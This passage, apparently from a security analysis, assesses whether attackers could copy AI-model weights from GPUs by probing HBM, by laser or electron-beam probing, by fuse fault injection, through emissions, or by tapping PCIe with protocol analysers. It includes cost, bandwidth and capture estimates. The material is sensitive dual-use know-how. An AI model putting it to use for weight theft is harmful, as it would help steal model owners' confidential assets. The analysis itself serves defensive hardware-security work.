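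A probing interposer for HBM would have to match this pattern on both faces, and its wiring would have to be about as fine as that of the silicon interposer below. Nobody could make one with ordinary circuit-board methods, and fitting it would be harder still. Of the 3,990 microbumps, 1,728 carry signals, and the probing interposer would need a joint for each of these on both faces, or 3,456 in total. If each joint worked 99.9% of the time, and failures were independent, all of them would work in only 3% of attempts. At 99.99% per joint, the chance of success would be 71% for one stack and 6% for all eight. Chip manufacturers reach such rates with specialised bonding machines, some of which align parts to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

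The extra board would also raise the HBM stack. Patel and colleagues note that HBM has to be as tall as the processor die beside it because one cooler serves both. A raised stack would hold the cooler away from the processor. An interposer causes the same problem on a GDDR card, but the processor here produces much more heat.

HBM's weak drivers are another obstacle. A driver is the circuit that sets the voltage on a wire, and HBM's drivers only need to send a signal a few millimetres. A wire of that length has a capacitance of roughly one picofarad, so a simple probe adding another picofarad would about double the load. Loranger and Moon, of the test-equipment maker FormFactor and the memory maker SK hynix, were initially concerned that HBM2's drivers could not send a signal as far as a test machine. They simulated four driver settings, from 6 to 15 milliamps, and found that 9 or 12 milliamps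 worked best.

The drivers can therefore drive some outside instruments, at least at HBM2's 2 Gb/s. But a finished GPU uses the driver setting that suits its own short wires. An attacker might need to change that setting, and the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

### One part in 256

An HBM3E stack has 16 memory channels, each split into two pseudo-channels that share command wires but have 32 data wires each. A GPU with eight stacks therefore has 256 pseudo-channels. If the GPU spreads its data evenly, a tap on one pseudo-channel captures 1/256 of the traffic, or about 0.4%. For a 200 GB model, that is 0.8 GB of scattered fragments.

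At a total memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, each pseudo-channel carries about 31 GB/s, more than an entire DDR4-2400 module. The analyser that Lee and colleagues used for Membuster has 64 GiB of memory, which a single pseudo-channel would fill in a little over two seconds.

Capturing one second of memory traffic at full speed would produce 8 TB of data. An attacker would need less than a second of traffic, because the GPU rereads the weights for every token. At full speed, the GPU can read all 288 GB of its memory in 36 milliseconds, and a single solid-state drive could hold that much data. The difficulty is recording it fast enough. Membuster's streaming analyser could save 4.8 GiB a second, so keeping up would take about 1,550 of them in parallel.

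An attacker could instead record one pseudo-channel at a time, since the weights do not change. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that a model may stay in the same place in GPU memory while it answers millions of requests, which lets an eavesdropper combine partial recordings. This would save storage if a logic analyser were already connected to every pseudo-channel, but it helps little with HBM, where making the connections is the hard part. The attacker would have to reach new wires inside the package for each of the 256 rounds and keep the GPU working throughout.

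As with other memory, the model's architecture would be an easier target than its weights. To learn only the network's dimensions, an attacker would need to tap about 20 wires, which carry the commands for one HBM3 memory channel, rather than the 8,192 data wires needed for a complete copy of the weights. However, all 20 command wires are still under the dies.

### How manufacturers probe HBM

Memory makers connect instruments to HBM's microbumps, but they do so before the stack goes into a package. One bad stack can ruin a finished accelerator, so they want to find it early. They test the memory wafers first, then the assembled stacks, for which they can use larger aluminium pads made for testing. They also test through the microbumps to check that the stack works at full speed.

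For this last test, Loranger and Moon used a custom probe card with about 4,000 springs, 55 micrometres (0.055 mm) apart. Behind the springs, a space transformer spreads the connections from a 6 by 3 mm area to a circuit board large enough to attach to a test machine. Their simulations showed that the setup could test all eight channels of an HBM2 stack at its rated 2 Gb/s. They also showed crosstalk, in which a signal on one wire disturbs its neighbours. The disturbance reached about 90 millivolts on 1.2-volt signals entering the memory and 150 millivolts on those leaving it.

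Armstrong, Kiyokawa and Nhin, in *Verification of Singulated HBM2 stacks with a KGS Test Cell*, then measured real stacks and contacted every signal. At 2 Gb/s, the results agreed well with the simulations. The tester had a wide window of time to read each bit correctly when only one channel was active, but the window shrank when all eight were active. An attacker would face the same effect, since a GPU running a language model keeps all its channels busy.

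Armstrong and colleagues also say their equipment demonstrated more than 3 Gb/s, but their 3.2 Gb/s result was a simulation. HBM3E runs at almost four times the speed they measured. Test equipment has presumably improved since HBM2, so this gap reflects the age of the public evidence more than what a memory maker can do today.

Probing also damages the microbumps. Loranger and Moon pressed flat-tipped probes onto bumps 33.5 micrometres wide. Six seconds of contact at room temperature left a flat spot 6.4 micrometres across, and an hour at 90 °C left one 24.1 micrometres across. Armstrong and colleagues also found deeper marks after longer, hotter or repeated contact. Manufacturers worry because a flattened bump may not solder properly. An attacker who needed a long recording from hot, working memory would cause damage near the upper end of this range.

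Smaller spacing between connections makes probing harder. Slessor (2024) explains in *Strategies for Probe to Enable Advanced Packaging* that shrinking a given probe design generally reduces the current it can carry before failing, which leads to more damage and repairs. Slessor is the chief executive of FormFactor, which sells probe cards, but still presents HBM's separate test pads as a way to avoid using the fine connections for all testing.

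The probe itself can cause the fault. *Systematic Signal Integrity Analysis on Fine Pitch Probe Card* (Kangrong and Umralkar, 2022) describes a signal problem in a probe card, found while testing silicon interposers for HBM. Kangrong and Umralkar had to develop a method for locating such problems. So even specialists with a custom card and a bare, accessible wafer had trouble telling the product's behaviour from the probe's.

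Factory probing shows that people can make reliable contact at this density, but it is weaker evidence that they can eavesdrop on a finished accelerator. In the factory, the microbumps are exposed. The test machine takes the processor's place, writing patterns to the memory and reading them back, so it does not intercept data passing between a processor and its memory. Once the stack is in a package, the microbumps are underneath it, soldered to the layer below.

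Removing the stack would expose them again. Patel and colleagues report that buyers in China have desoldered HBM from packages to get around export controls, so stacks can survive removal. But HBM loses its contents soon after it loses power, which didn't matter to those buyers because they only wanted working memory chips.

### NVIDIA's case for leaving HBM unencrypted

NVIDIA considers HBM secure against common physical attack tools, such as probing interposers, because it is inside the package. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as probing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) makes the same distinction for the company's first GPU with full confidential computing.

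This claim holds for common tools. Test-equipment companies sell DDR interposers that fit connectors or solder balls, and HBM's data wires reach neither. Chip laboratories have tools that can cut down to much smaller wires, but these are very different from the second-hand analysers used in WireTap and TEE.fail. The claim does not mean that tapping HBM is impossible, and NVIDIA does not promise to stop someone with such a laboratory.

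The other half of NVIDIA's promise has held up less well. Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that interposers on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". For system memory, that depends on encryption by Intel's or AMD's CPU, which TEE.fail got around with an interposer. Customers may therefore have more reason to worry about system memory, where NVIDIA relies on another company's encryption, than about the unencrypted HBM.

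Researchers often assume, as NVIDIA does, that HBM can be trusted. *LÆGIS*, Yang and Jog's design for speeding up confidential computing on GPUs, stores security data in HBM. When a GPU runs out of memory, it can move data to and from the CPU's memory, and confidential computing requires that data to be encrypted in transit. At present the CPU and GPU have to agree on a fresh value for each transfer in strict order, which causes delays. LÆGIS keeps these values in HBM so that the CPU can encrypt data ahead of time. In simulations based on measurements from real hardware, this made programs 2.2 times faster on average than ordinary GPU confidential computing with the default settings.

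Yang and Jog trace the assumption back to Graviton, a 2018 design for trusted computing on GPUs, which treated HBM as extremely hard to snoop on or tamper with. They also cite BOLT, a 2025 design for hiding which database entries a program looks up. BOLT relies on HBM to conceal both the contents of memory and the pattern of accesses. A successful tap on the command wires alone could reveal that pattern and defeat BOLT's purpose. The same tap on LÆGIS would reveal little that the attacker did not already have, because the weights in the same memory are readable anyway.

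The number of papers that trust HBM is not much evidence that it is safe, because they base that assumption on how the package is built and don't report attempts to tap one. Yang and Jog add that there are no publicly known Rowhammer attacks on the HBM of server GPUs. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and researchers have demonstrated it on a GPU with GDDR6. But it works through software and changes data, so the lack of known attacks on HBM is little evidence about whether someone could read it with a probe.

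Jain and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that hardware probing could recover readable weights from HBM even with confidential computing switched on. This would follow if an attacker could reach the wires, because the data in HBM is not encrypted, but they do not demonstrate it. The attacks they cite as proven went through PCIe or software. Their defence, CloakLM, shuffles the weights and scatters them over memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They say it is meant to make attacks harder and do not claim that it keeps the weights secret.

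### What encryption would cost

Leaving HBM unencrypted lets the GPU use its full memory bandwidth in confidential mode. This matters for language models because how fast a GPU produces tokens usually depends on how fast it can read the weights. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting HBM would carry a "prohibitive overhead", but they give no measurement.

The overhead depends on the kind of encryption. Yang and Jog model a hardware engine for AES, the standard cipher, that processes 16 bytes per clock cycle. At two billion cycles a second, one engine handles 32 GB/s, so keeping up with 8 TB/s would take 250 of them, or about one for each pseudo-channel. The engines would use chip area and power, and would add 40 cycles, or 20 nanoseconds, to each read. GPUs are good at hiding delays of this size by running other work in the meantime. So "prohibitive" seems too strong for deterministic encryption,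 which needs no extra data in memory.

Stronger encryption uses much more memory and bandwidth. It needs a counter and a check value for every block of memory, and Yang and Jog note that Intel's SGX reserved 25% of its protected memory for such data. On a B300, the same share would be 72 GB. The GPU would also have to read the extra data. If every 64 bytes came with an 8-byte check value, memory traffic would rise by 12.5%, and a model limited by bandwidth would produce about 11% fewer tokens a second, not including the effect of any traffic for the counters.

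Deterministic encryption might be enough to protect the weights from a passive tap, since a dictionary attack is of little use against them. But it would leave the model's architecture exposed and would not stop someone from replaying old data. NVIDIA could reasonably decide that this partial protection is not worth the chip area as long as nobody can tap HBM. That decision would look worse if someone published a practical tap, because existing GPUs have no encryption engines on the path to their memory and a software update could not add them.

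### AMD and Google

AMD has a similar design problem. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists several security features for the MI455X, including a trusted starting point in the silicon, a standard protocol for checking a device's identity, and a trusted execution environment that extends to input and output. An accelerator could have all of these and still leave data in HBM readable, so a customer concerned about physical probing would have to ask AMD whether the MI455X encrypts that data.

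Google goes further in its general promises. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs its Gemini models on the company's own accelerators, called TPUs. Google says memory encryption protects the system against physical theft of data, and that its "hardened TPU platform" offers security comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. But the service also uses AMD CPUs that encrypt their own memory, and Google does not specify whether the memory encryption it describes covers the TPUs' HBM. Google also relies on guards and access controls at its data centers, which protect HBM whether or not it is encrypted.

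Google hired the security company NCC Group to review this service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any practical AI system must compute on readable data and that users have to trust whoever makes the hardware. Methods that compute directly on encrypted data exist but are far too slow. The paper also notes that a chip's designers and builders can always add a hidden way to extract data. Adding a tap during manufacturing is probably the most plausible way to reach HBM's wires, because the manufacturer can install it before the package is closed and test it like any other part. But this requires a corrupt or compromised manufacturer, and an intruder in a data center has no such opportunity.

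Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* announces a TPU 8tx "optimized for secure and confidential inference" for governments and regulated businesses. If Google encrypts the HBM of any accelerator, the TPU 8tx would be an obvious candidate, but the description fits equally well with a chip that relies on its package to protect unencrypted memory.

VentureBeat's report that NVIDIA's Rubin encrypts every bus probably refers to the links between packages. Yang and Jog, who cite NVIDIA's announcement of Rubin, still describe the company's current confidential computing as treating HBM as trusted.

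### HBM4 and custom base dies

HBM4 makes a tap harder in most respects. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Redefining XPU Memory For AI Data Centers Through Custom HBM4*, the chip designer Alphawave Semi explains that the interface fits twice as many data wires as HBM3E into the same length of die edge. The wiring has to be denser, which makes crosstalk harder to control. Each stack also has 64 pseudo-channels instead of 32. The MI455X has twelve stacks and therefore 768 pseudo-channels, so a tap on one would capture 0.13% of the memory traffic. Capturing all the traffic for one second would produce 23.3 TB of data.

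Alphawave Semi is adding equalisation to its designs for HBM4E, the next version, which could slightly help an attacker. Equalisation circuits correct for the distortion a signal picks up along a wire, so a receiver that has them might also tolerate some of the distortion from a probe. The attacker's instrument would then need to correct the signal too, and the wires would still be just as hard to reach.

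Custom base dies would change what travels over those wires. The memory controller, which turns the processor's requests into memory commands, has traditionally been on the processor die. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that NVIDIA is offering partners a custom base die that reduces the memory circuitry on the processor. If a base die takes over the controller's work, the wires leading to it no longer have to carry standard HBM commands. An eavesdropper might then have to decode a private protocol, though such a protocol is not a substitute for encryption.

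A custom base die could also contain encryption engines, which would protect data inside the stack. But the wires between the stack and the processor would still carry readable weights. To protect those wires, the processor die would have to do the encryption, which would use up some of the space that custom base dies are meant to save.

A return to memory outside the package would help an attacker more. Patel and colleagues mention designs that combine HBM with LPDDR to give an accelerator more capacity. If the LPDDR chips sat on the circuit board and held part of the weights, those weights would again travel over wires that a technician with a soldering station could reach.

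## Opening the package, and ways around it

Chip companies often open packages like those of AI accelerators to find out why a chip failed, and their laboratories can examine wires much finer than those leading to HBM. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated reading live HBM traffic with a probe. The closest published experiment used a laser to read signals between dies on a silicon interposer, in a chip without HBM.

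An attacker could also avoid the HBM wires by using the chip's test ports, changing its security settings or picking up its emissions.

### What laboratory tools can reach

X-ray scans show how a package is built without damaging it. Lin and Landin's *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging*, a guide from the microscope maker Thermo Fisher, gives a resolution of about one micrometre for ordinary scans and 50 nanometres for the finest, which can take over an hour. Microbumps are tens of micrometres wide, so a scan can locate all of them. X-rays show the metal wires but not their voltages, so they don't reveal the data on them. Ultrasound and thermal imaging, which laboratories use to find cracks and hot spots, don't reveal data either.

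Removing the cooler, and the lid if there is one, exposes the back of the processor die, because the die is mounted with its transistors facing down. The HBM wires are still hidden underneath. To uncover them, a laboratory could use a focused ion beam, which removes material with nanometre precision. A beam from below would have to cut through the substrate, which carries the processor's power. A GPU that uses a kilowatt at slightly under one volt draws more than a thousand amps, so there is little room to cut holes in the wiring that supplies it.

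Fine needles can read a wire once its metal is exposed. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* that the most advanced commercial probe station had at most eight needles. A single HBM3 channel has more command wires than that, roughly 20, and a GPU with eight stacks has 8,192 data wires.

An electron beam can read a wire's voltage without touching it. *E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers* (2026) describes using an ion beam to uncover a wire inside a microcontroller, a small processor for simple devices. An electron beam then read data leaving the chip's flash memory on that wire, one of 256 in parallel. The electron beam captured single operations, whereas many other methods must average over repeated ones. However, the chip has to be in a vacuum chamber, and the beam reads one wire at a time.

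A laser can reach transistors through the back of the die because silicon is transparent to infrared light. A transistor's voltage slightly changes the light it reflects. If the laser stays on one spot, the reflection shows how the voltage there changes over time. Scanning the laser over an area while the chip's clock is stopped can show which transistors are on, and so what data the circuit holds.

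| Tool | What it reaches | Signals read at once | State of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scan | Layout of the whole package | None | Can be off |
| Ion beam | Buried wires, by removing what covers them | None by itself | Normally off |
| Needles | Bare metal | Up to eight | Running, if it survived the cutting |
| Electron beam | Wires near an opened surface | One | Running in a vacuum |
| Laser on one spot | Transistors, through the silicon | One | Running and repeating the same operation |
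| Scanning laser | Transistors, through the silicon | All in the scanned area | Clock stopped |

These tools are cheap to rent. Krachenfels and colleagues put the rental price of a laser microscope at about $300 an hour, including an operator. The other instruments probably rent for similar amounts, though buying one can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million.

### What lasers have read so far

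Krachenfels and colleagues used the scanning method to extract an encryption key from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The chip protected the key by splitting it into random parts. This defence assumes an attacker can watch only a few wires at a time, but each laser scan covered 720 registers, the small circuits that hold data between steps. A scan took about two hours, and the researchers needed twelve to work out the key without knowing which register held what. At the rental price, the 24 hours of scanning would have cost $7,200.

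*Chypnosis* (2025) lists similar successes on FPGA registers and on the built-in memory of microcontrollers. These targets are small and use little power, and their owners could stop the clock.

*Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, presented at a test conference in 2024, is more relevant to HBM. Deric, Mitard and colleagues probed a large FPGA made of three dies side by side on a silicon interposer, with 17,280 wires between neighbouring dies. The chip kept working after they removed its heat sink and lid, and they then read signals on their way to the interposer by aiming a laser at the wires' drivers.

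These drivers were easier to read than ordinary circuits on the same die. A wire between dies has more capacitance than a short wire within one, so driving it takes larger transistors. With 100 repetitions of the test signal, the signal-to-noise ratio was 34 for the drivers and 12 for ordinary registers. The team needed a couple of hours to find the right spots on an unfamiliar chip.

Unlike a metal probe, the laser barely disturbed the signal. It delayed the signal by only 0.8 picoseconds, less than 1% of the time an HBM3E wire spends on each bit. Deric and colleagues built a sensor to detect this delay, but found that it could not reliably tell the laser's effect from that of ordinary temperature changes.

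This is the best evidence that the package is not a complete barrier. HBM also uses short wires between dies, and the drivers on the processor's side are under silicon that laser light can pass through. The microbumps are about 55 micrometres apart, and a good laser microscope can resolve details of about 0.2 micrometres, so it should be able to distinguish neighbouring drivers.

Small transistors elsewhere on the die are somewhat harder to probe. *Extracting signals in crosstalk environments through Laser Perturbation Probing* (2026) explains that in the newest chips several transistors fit under one laser spot, which mixes their signals, and proposes a way to separate them. This mixing matters less for the large drivers that serve HBM.

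### Why a running accelerator is a harder target

Deric and colleagues chose the signal, a regular 100 MHz square wave, and the chip repeated it as often as they liked. An accelerator running a language model differs from this setup in several ways.

Heat is the most obvious problem, because the laser needs a clear view of the back of the processor, where the cooler sits. Warming 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, about 0.7 mm thick, by one degree takes about two joules. A processor that size running at a kilowatt without cooling would heat up by about 500 °C a second, so it would overheat in a fraction of a second. Smart cards and microcontrollers use so little power that they can run uncovered.

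Chip makers have ways to cool a processor while looking at it, such as transparent diamond windows, because they need to find faults in their own high-power chips. An attacker could also run the GPU slowly to reduce the heat, much as WireTap slowed server memory. So heat makes the attack harder and more specialised, but does not rule it out.

Laser probing also requires a repeating signal. *Electrons vs. Photons* (2023) notes that attacks through the back of a chip typically require the attacker to make circuits switch at chosen frequencies or repeat the same operation many times, which may not be possible. Language models partly provide this repetition without the attacker's intervention, since the GPU rereads the same weights for every token.

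A rough calculation shows how much that could help. In the 36 milliseconds that a GPU needs to read all 288 GB of its HBM, each data wire carries about 280 million bits. Deric and colleagues got a clear signal from 100 repetitions at 100 MHz. An HBM3E wire can alternate at 3.9 GHz, 39 times as fast. A detector that follows faster signals also picks up proportionally more noise, so it would need about 3,900 repetitions. At 36 milliseconds each, these would take 140 seconds per wire, or 13 days for all 8,192 wires, and cost about $96,000 in rental.

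This estimate is far too optimistic, and the rental price is a poor guide to how hard the attack would be. It depends on the GPU reading its memory in exactly the same order every time, with timing that varies by much less than the 128 picoseconds each bit lasts. But the memory controller reorders requests, and the memory regularly pauses to refresh its contents. Users' prompts also add data that changes from one token to the next. Averaging recordings that don't line up would blur different bits together. The attacker would also need a signal that marks the start of each repetition.

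Laser probing would also be harder when the GPU reads weights, because the drivers that send them are in the HBM's base die, under a stack of memory dies that would block the laser. The attacker would have to read the incoming signal at the processor's end of the wire, but Deric and colleagues tested only drivers. The processor drives the wires itself when it writes the weights to HBM, but it normally does this only once each time the model loads.

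The scanning method needs no repetition, but it requires stopping the clock. It could capture only what is on the processor die at that moment, a tiny part of a large model. A memory cell on a modern processor is also about the size of the laser spot or smaller, so neighbouring bits would be hard to separate.

Future chips may be harder to see into. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that packages drawing several kilowatts produce more heat than conventional cooling can handle, and that TSMC and Microsoft have shown designs that push coolant directly into the silicon. Chip makers are also moving power wiring to the back of the die, where its metal would block the laser light used for probing. Laboratories still need to find faults, so they are already looking for alternatives. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), a trade magazine, describes newer probing methods that could replace lasers on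 such chips and take measurements from live circuits.

Deric and colleagues suggest a fairly simple defence against the averaging. The sending die would combine its data with a fresh stream of random bits and send those bits along too, so the receiver could undo the change. The signal on any one wire would then differ each time, even if the data were the same, and an attacker would have to read the data and the random bits at the same time. For HBM, sending a random bit with every data bit would double the traffic, so a practical version would probably need both ends to generate the same random stream.

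### Would an attempt destroy the chip?

Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, judge that probing HBM would be hard and would probably ruin the chip, because modern GPU packages have dense wiring and protective layers. They say this when explaining which attacks their study leaves out, and they did not try to open a GPU. Their experiments covered software and the link between CPU and GPU.

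Their judgement is convincing for needles and ion beams, which have to reach bare metal. On a GPU, an attacker would have to cut into the most crowded part of the package and then get the damaged chip to run a model. The risk of damage is less clear for lasers, since Deric and colleagues removed the lid from a multi-die package and took measurements without cutting into any silicon. A laser attack on HBM seems more likely to fail because the attacker can't recover the signal than because the chip breaks.

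A high risk of damage also deters some attackers less than others. Someone who has stolen a single server may get only one try. A cloud operator or government with many GPUs of the same model could practise on spares, map the drivers on one chip and use that map on another. But it would still have to keep the final chip running with the victim's weights in memory.

### Test and debug ports

Manufacturers build test ports into chips so that they can find faults without opening the package. A common one is JTAG, a standard connection that can control a chip's internal circuits and read their state. An attacker who could use such a port might be able to read data from the GPU's memory through the GPU itself, without tapping 8,192 wires.

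According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA closes this route on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs by disabling JTAG when confidential computing is on. It also restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor and repair machines remotely. The controller can normally collect detailed information about a GPU, but in confidential mode it can collect only the card's general health.

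Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters that profiling tools read. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on, so customers should check that a GPU is not in that mode before sending it a secret model.

The company makes no such promise for GPUs outside confidential mode. This may not matter much, because without confidential computing, someone with full control of the server can usually copy the weights with ordinary software.

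HBM's own test port, called direct access, does not carry the normal traffic, but it can operate the memory, so it might in principle be able to read what is stored there. NVIDIA's description of its confidential mode mentions JTAG but not direct access, so it is unclear from that description whether the port can be reached on a finished GPU and what would block it.

Chip makers also have reasons to make their products easier to examine. Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's William Lo described a shift towards planning for testing early in chip design, including "probing-friendly architectures". This would help engineers find faults in complicated packages, but it would also help attackers if the chip maker did not lock these features in the finished product.

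### The GA100 fault injection

The locks on a chip's features often depend on fuses, tiny switches that the manufacturer sets permanently. In November 2026, a developer called Kate showed in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that the fuses on NVIDIA's GA100 die could be changed after it left the factory. The GA100 is used in the A100 accelerator and in the CMP 170HX, a card sold for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Kate used a kind of attack known as fault injection, in which brief disturbances to the chip's supply voltage made the circuit that controls the fuses allow changes it should have blocked.

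The 8 GB version of the mining card contains 80 GB of HBM, most of which NVIDIA disabled. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that Kate unlocked all 80 GB on nine of ten cards and 64 GB on the other. Kate also enabled NVLink, sped up the PCIe connection, and turned on 120 to 126 of the GPU's 128 compute units. A normal A100 has 108 enabled. In one benchmark, an unlocked card was 18% faster than an A100.

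Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, says the custom circuit board costs $8 to $10. Ernicke adds that the work requires soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts. The fuse changes are permanent, and a mistake can ruin the card.

Kate's attack unlocked unused memory on mining cards. It did not read anyone's data, tap the HBM wires or recover a model. The result matters here because NVIDIA also uses fuses for security features. Kate points out that burning a fuse should only add restrictions to a chip, because it is practically irreversible, but that on the GA100 burning more fuses can remove restrictions.

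If a newer GPU had a similar flaw, an attacker might be able to reopen a debug port or load unapproved firmware. The attacker could then use the GPU to read its own memory, which would cost much less than a laser attack. DDRop similarly uses a CPU to attack its own memory.

This may not work on current accelerators. The GA100 predates NVIDIA's confidential computing, and there seems to be no public report of the same flaw in Hopper or Blackwell. The attacker would have to change the fuses before the victim loaded a model, and the altered GPU would then have to pass attestation. It might still have its genuine identity key, so whether it passed would depend on whether the attestation report reflects the changed settings. Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing, but a flaw in the silicon may be impossible to fix on cards already sold.

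### Emissions and neighbouring dies

Every chip gives off weak electromagnetic signals, and its power consumption changes with the work it does. An attacker can measure both from outside the package, and encrypting the HBM would not hide them. Gu and colleagues list electromagnetic leaks among the known weaknesses of NVIDIA GPUs, but note that attacks on the GPU itself typically assume that the attacker and victim share access to it.

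These signals reveal timing much more easily than data. Thousands of HBM wires switch at the same time, and an antenna outside the package picks up their combined emissions along with those from the rest of the processor. The overall rhythm may still be visible, though. Suppose a GPU reads 200 GB of weights for every token at 8 TB a second. Each token then takes 25 milliseconds, and if the model has 80 similar layers, each layer takes about 0.3 milliseconds. An attacker who could see these patterns and knew the memory bandwidth could estimate the number of layers and their size. In a rack with 72 GPUs, the attacker would also have to separate one GPU's signals from those of its neighbours.

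Researchers have recovered weights of small image-recognition networks from the emissions of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, low-power computers for robots and cameras. They guessed a weight, predicted how it would affect the signal and checked the prediction against many measurements. The same approach would be much harder on a data-center GPU, which does far more calculations at once. Recovering a large language model would also mean finding billions of weights.

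A sensor inside the package would be closer to the source. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls a die with a radio antenna and uses it to listen to the die next to it. They tested this by simulating a simple circuit with an eight-bit key in decades-old 130-nanometre technology. The simulated antenna picked up information related to the circuit's activity. But an eight-bit key has only 256 possible values, and the usual accelerator package contains no radio die.

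*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) considers packages that combine dies from several companies, where one die might spy on messages between the others or forge them. The paper proposes putting monitoring circuits in the silicon interposer to block forbidden memory accesses. This could stop a malicious die from requesting data it should not have, but it would not stop probing with a laser or an antenna, which doesn't involve a memory request.

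## What can be read from PCIe

Weights have to enter the GPU's package before they can reach HBM, and in most servers they enter over PCIe. This link is much easier to probe than the wires inside the package because it runs across circuit boards and through connectors, and several companies sell instruments for recording it. Researchers used one of these instruments to copy complete neural networks, including the weights, from the traffic to a GPU. NVIDIA has since added encryption, but the server's operator has to turn it on, and an eavesdropper can still learn something from the encrypted traffic.

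### Reaching the wires

PCIe is an open standard, so cards, slots and cables from different manufacturers work together. When something goes wrong, the engineers who design these parts examine the traffic with a protocol analyser, which records the signals and decodes them into reads and writes. Teledyne LeCroy's *Summit T516 Protocol Analyzer for PCI Express 5.0 and CXL* lists probing interposers for card slots, solid-state drives, network cards and internal cables, and probes that attach directly to the wires on a circuit board.

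Plug-in accelerators, such as NVIDIA's L40S and RTX PRO 6000, are the simplest to probe because an interposer fits between the card and its slot. Some servers mount cards on risers, small boards that extend a slot and add another connector to the path.

The GPUs in an HGX server are harder to reach. Each one is a module that lies flat on a shared baseboard and plugs into NVIDIA's own type of connector. Test-equipment makers don't seem to advertise an interposer for this connector. From there, the PCIe wires cross the baseboard and pass through more connectors to reach the CPUs. In some servers this path includes a standard cable or slot, where an off-the-shelf interposer would fit. In others, an attacker would have to attach fine probes to the board wherever the wires come to the surface, which is delicate work but doesn't require opening the package.

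In Vera Rubin machines, a PCIe tap could miss the weights altogether if they come from the CPU's memory, because a version of NVLink connects the CPU and GPU.

Although PCIe is easy to reach, it is too fast for the home-made taps that worked on server memory. Each lane of a PCIe 5.0 link carries 32 Gb/s in each direction over one pair of wires, so a bit lasts only 31 picoseconds. A simple probe that adds one picofarad would slow each voltage change to roughly 50 picoseconds, which is longer than the bit lasts. PCIe 6.0 has the same symbol length but uses four voltage levels instead of two, which leaves less room for noise. However, PCIe links can run at lower speeds, down to 2.5 Gb/s per lane, where a bit lasts 400 picoseconds. An attacker who got the link to slow down might manage with cheaper equipment, as WireTap did with DDR4.

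### Seconds of recording

A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries 64 GB/s in each direction, or more than a terabit per second in total, according to Electronic Design's *VIAVI Claims First 8-Lane Analyzer Platform for PCIe 5.0* (2020). PCIe 6.0 doubles the total to 256 GB/s (Rohde & Schwarz, *PCIe test solutions*).

The analyser with the most memory relative to its link speed holds only about two seconds of such traffic, and some hold a quarter of a second or less. Teledyne LeCroy's Summit T516 has 256 GB of memory for PCIe 5.0, and its Summit M616 has 64 GB for the faster PCIe 6.0, according to Teledyne LeCroy's *PCIe 6.0 Technology*. VIAVI's *Xgig 6P16 Analyzer / Exerciser for PCI Express 6.0* also lists 64 GB, split evenly between the two directions. SerialTek's Kodiak analysers have 144 GB for PCIe 5.0 and 288 GB for PCIe 6.0.

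| Analyser | PCIe version | Memory | Time to fill at full speed, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit T516, full memory | 5.0 | 256 GB | 2.0 s |
| Summit T516, basic licence | 5.0 | 8 GB | 0.06 s |
| Kodiak | 5.0 | 144 GB | 1.1 s |
| Summit M616 | 6.0 | 64 GB | 0.25 s |
| Xgig 6P16 | 6.0 | 64 GB | 0.25 s |
| Kodiak | 6.0 | 288 GB | 1.1 s |

These times are somewhat optimistic, since an analyser also has to store packet headers and timestamps. But traffic during loading goes mostly in one direction, and it often runs well below full speed because the weights come from slower drives or a network.

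For stealing weights, the amount of data matters more than the number of seconds. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights spread evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU's PCIe link carries 125 GB of them. If a T516 reserves half its memory for each direction, it has 128 GB for the incoming weights, barely enough for one GPU's share even without overhead. An attacker would need eight analysers, or one analyser and eight loads of the same model. This is still far more manageable than tapping HBM, where the same GPU would have 256 pseudo-channels to tap.

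Manufacturers don't publish prices for these instruments. The clearest clue is the $2,516 Keysight charges for an extra year of service on its PCIe 5.0 exerciser, a related device that generates test traffic. If a year of service costs 2% to 5% of the purchase price, the exerciser costs about $50,000 to $126,000. As a rough guess, a new 16-lane analyser with plenty of memory and the right interposer probably costs from about $100,000 to a few hundred thousand dollars.

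Renting would be cheaper, but rental units may come with little memory. TRS-RenTelco offers a T516 with a 16 GB option, and Rentaltec lists one with a licence for only 8 GB. The equipment also varies in size. The M616 weighs 12 kg, whereas the model in Keysight's *P5552A PCI Express Protocol Analyzer* has a built-in interposer and needs no separate chassis.

### What crosses the link

The weights cross PCIe when the server loads the model and normally stay in HBM afterwards, so a tap that starts recording after the load will miss them. But servers reload their models after updates, crashes and restarts, so an attacker could wait for the next load, or trigger one if they control the server.

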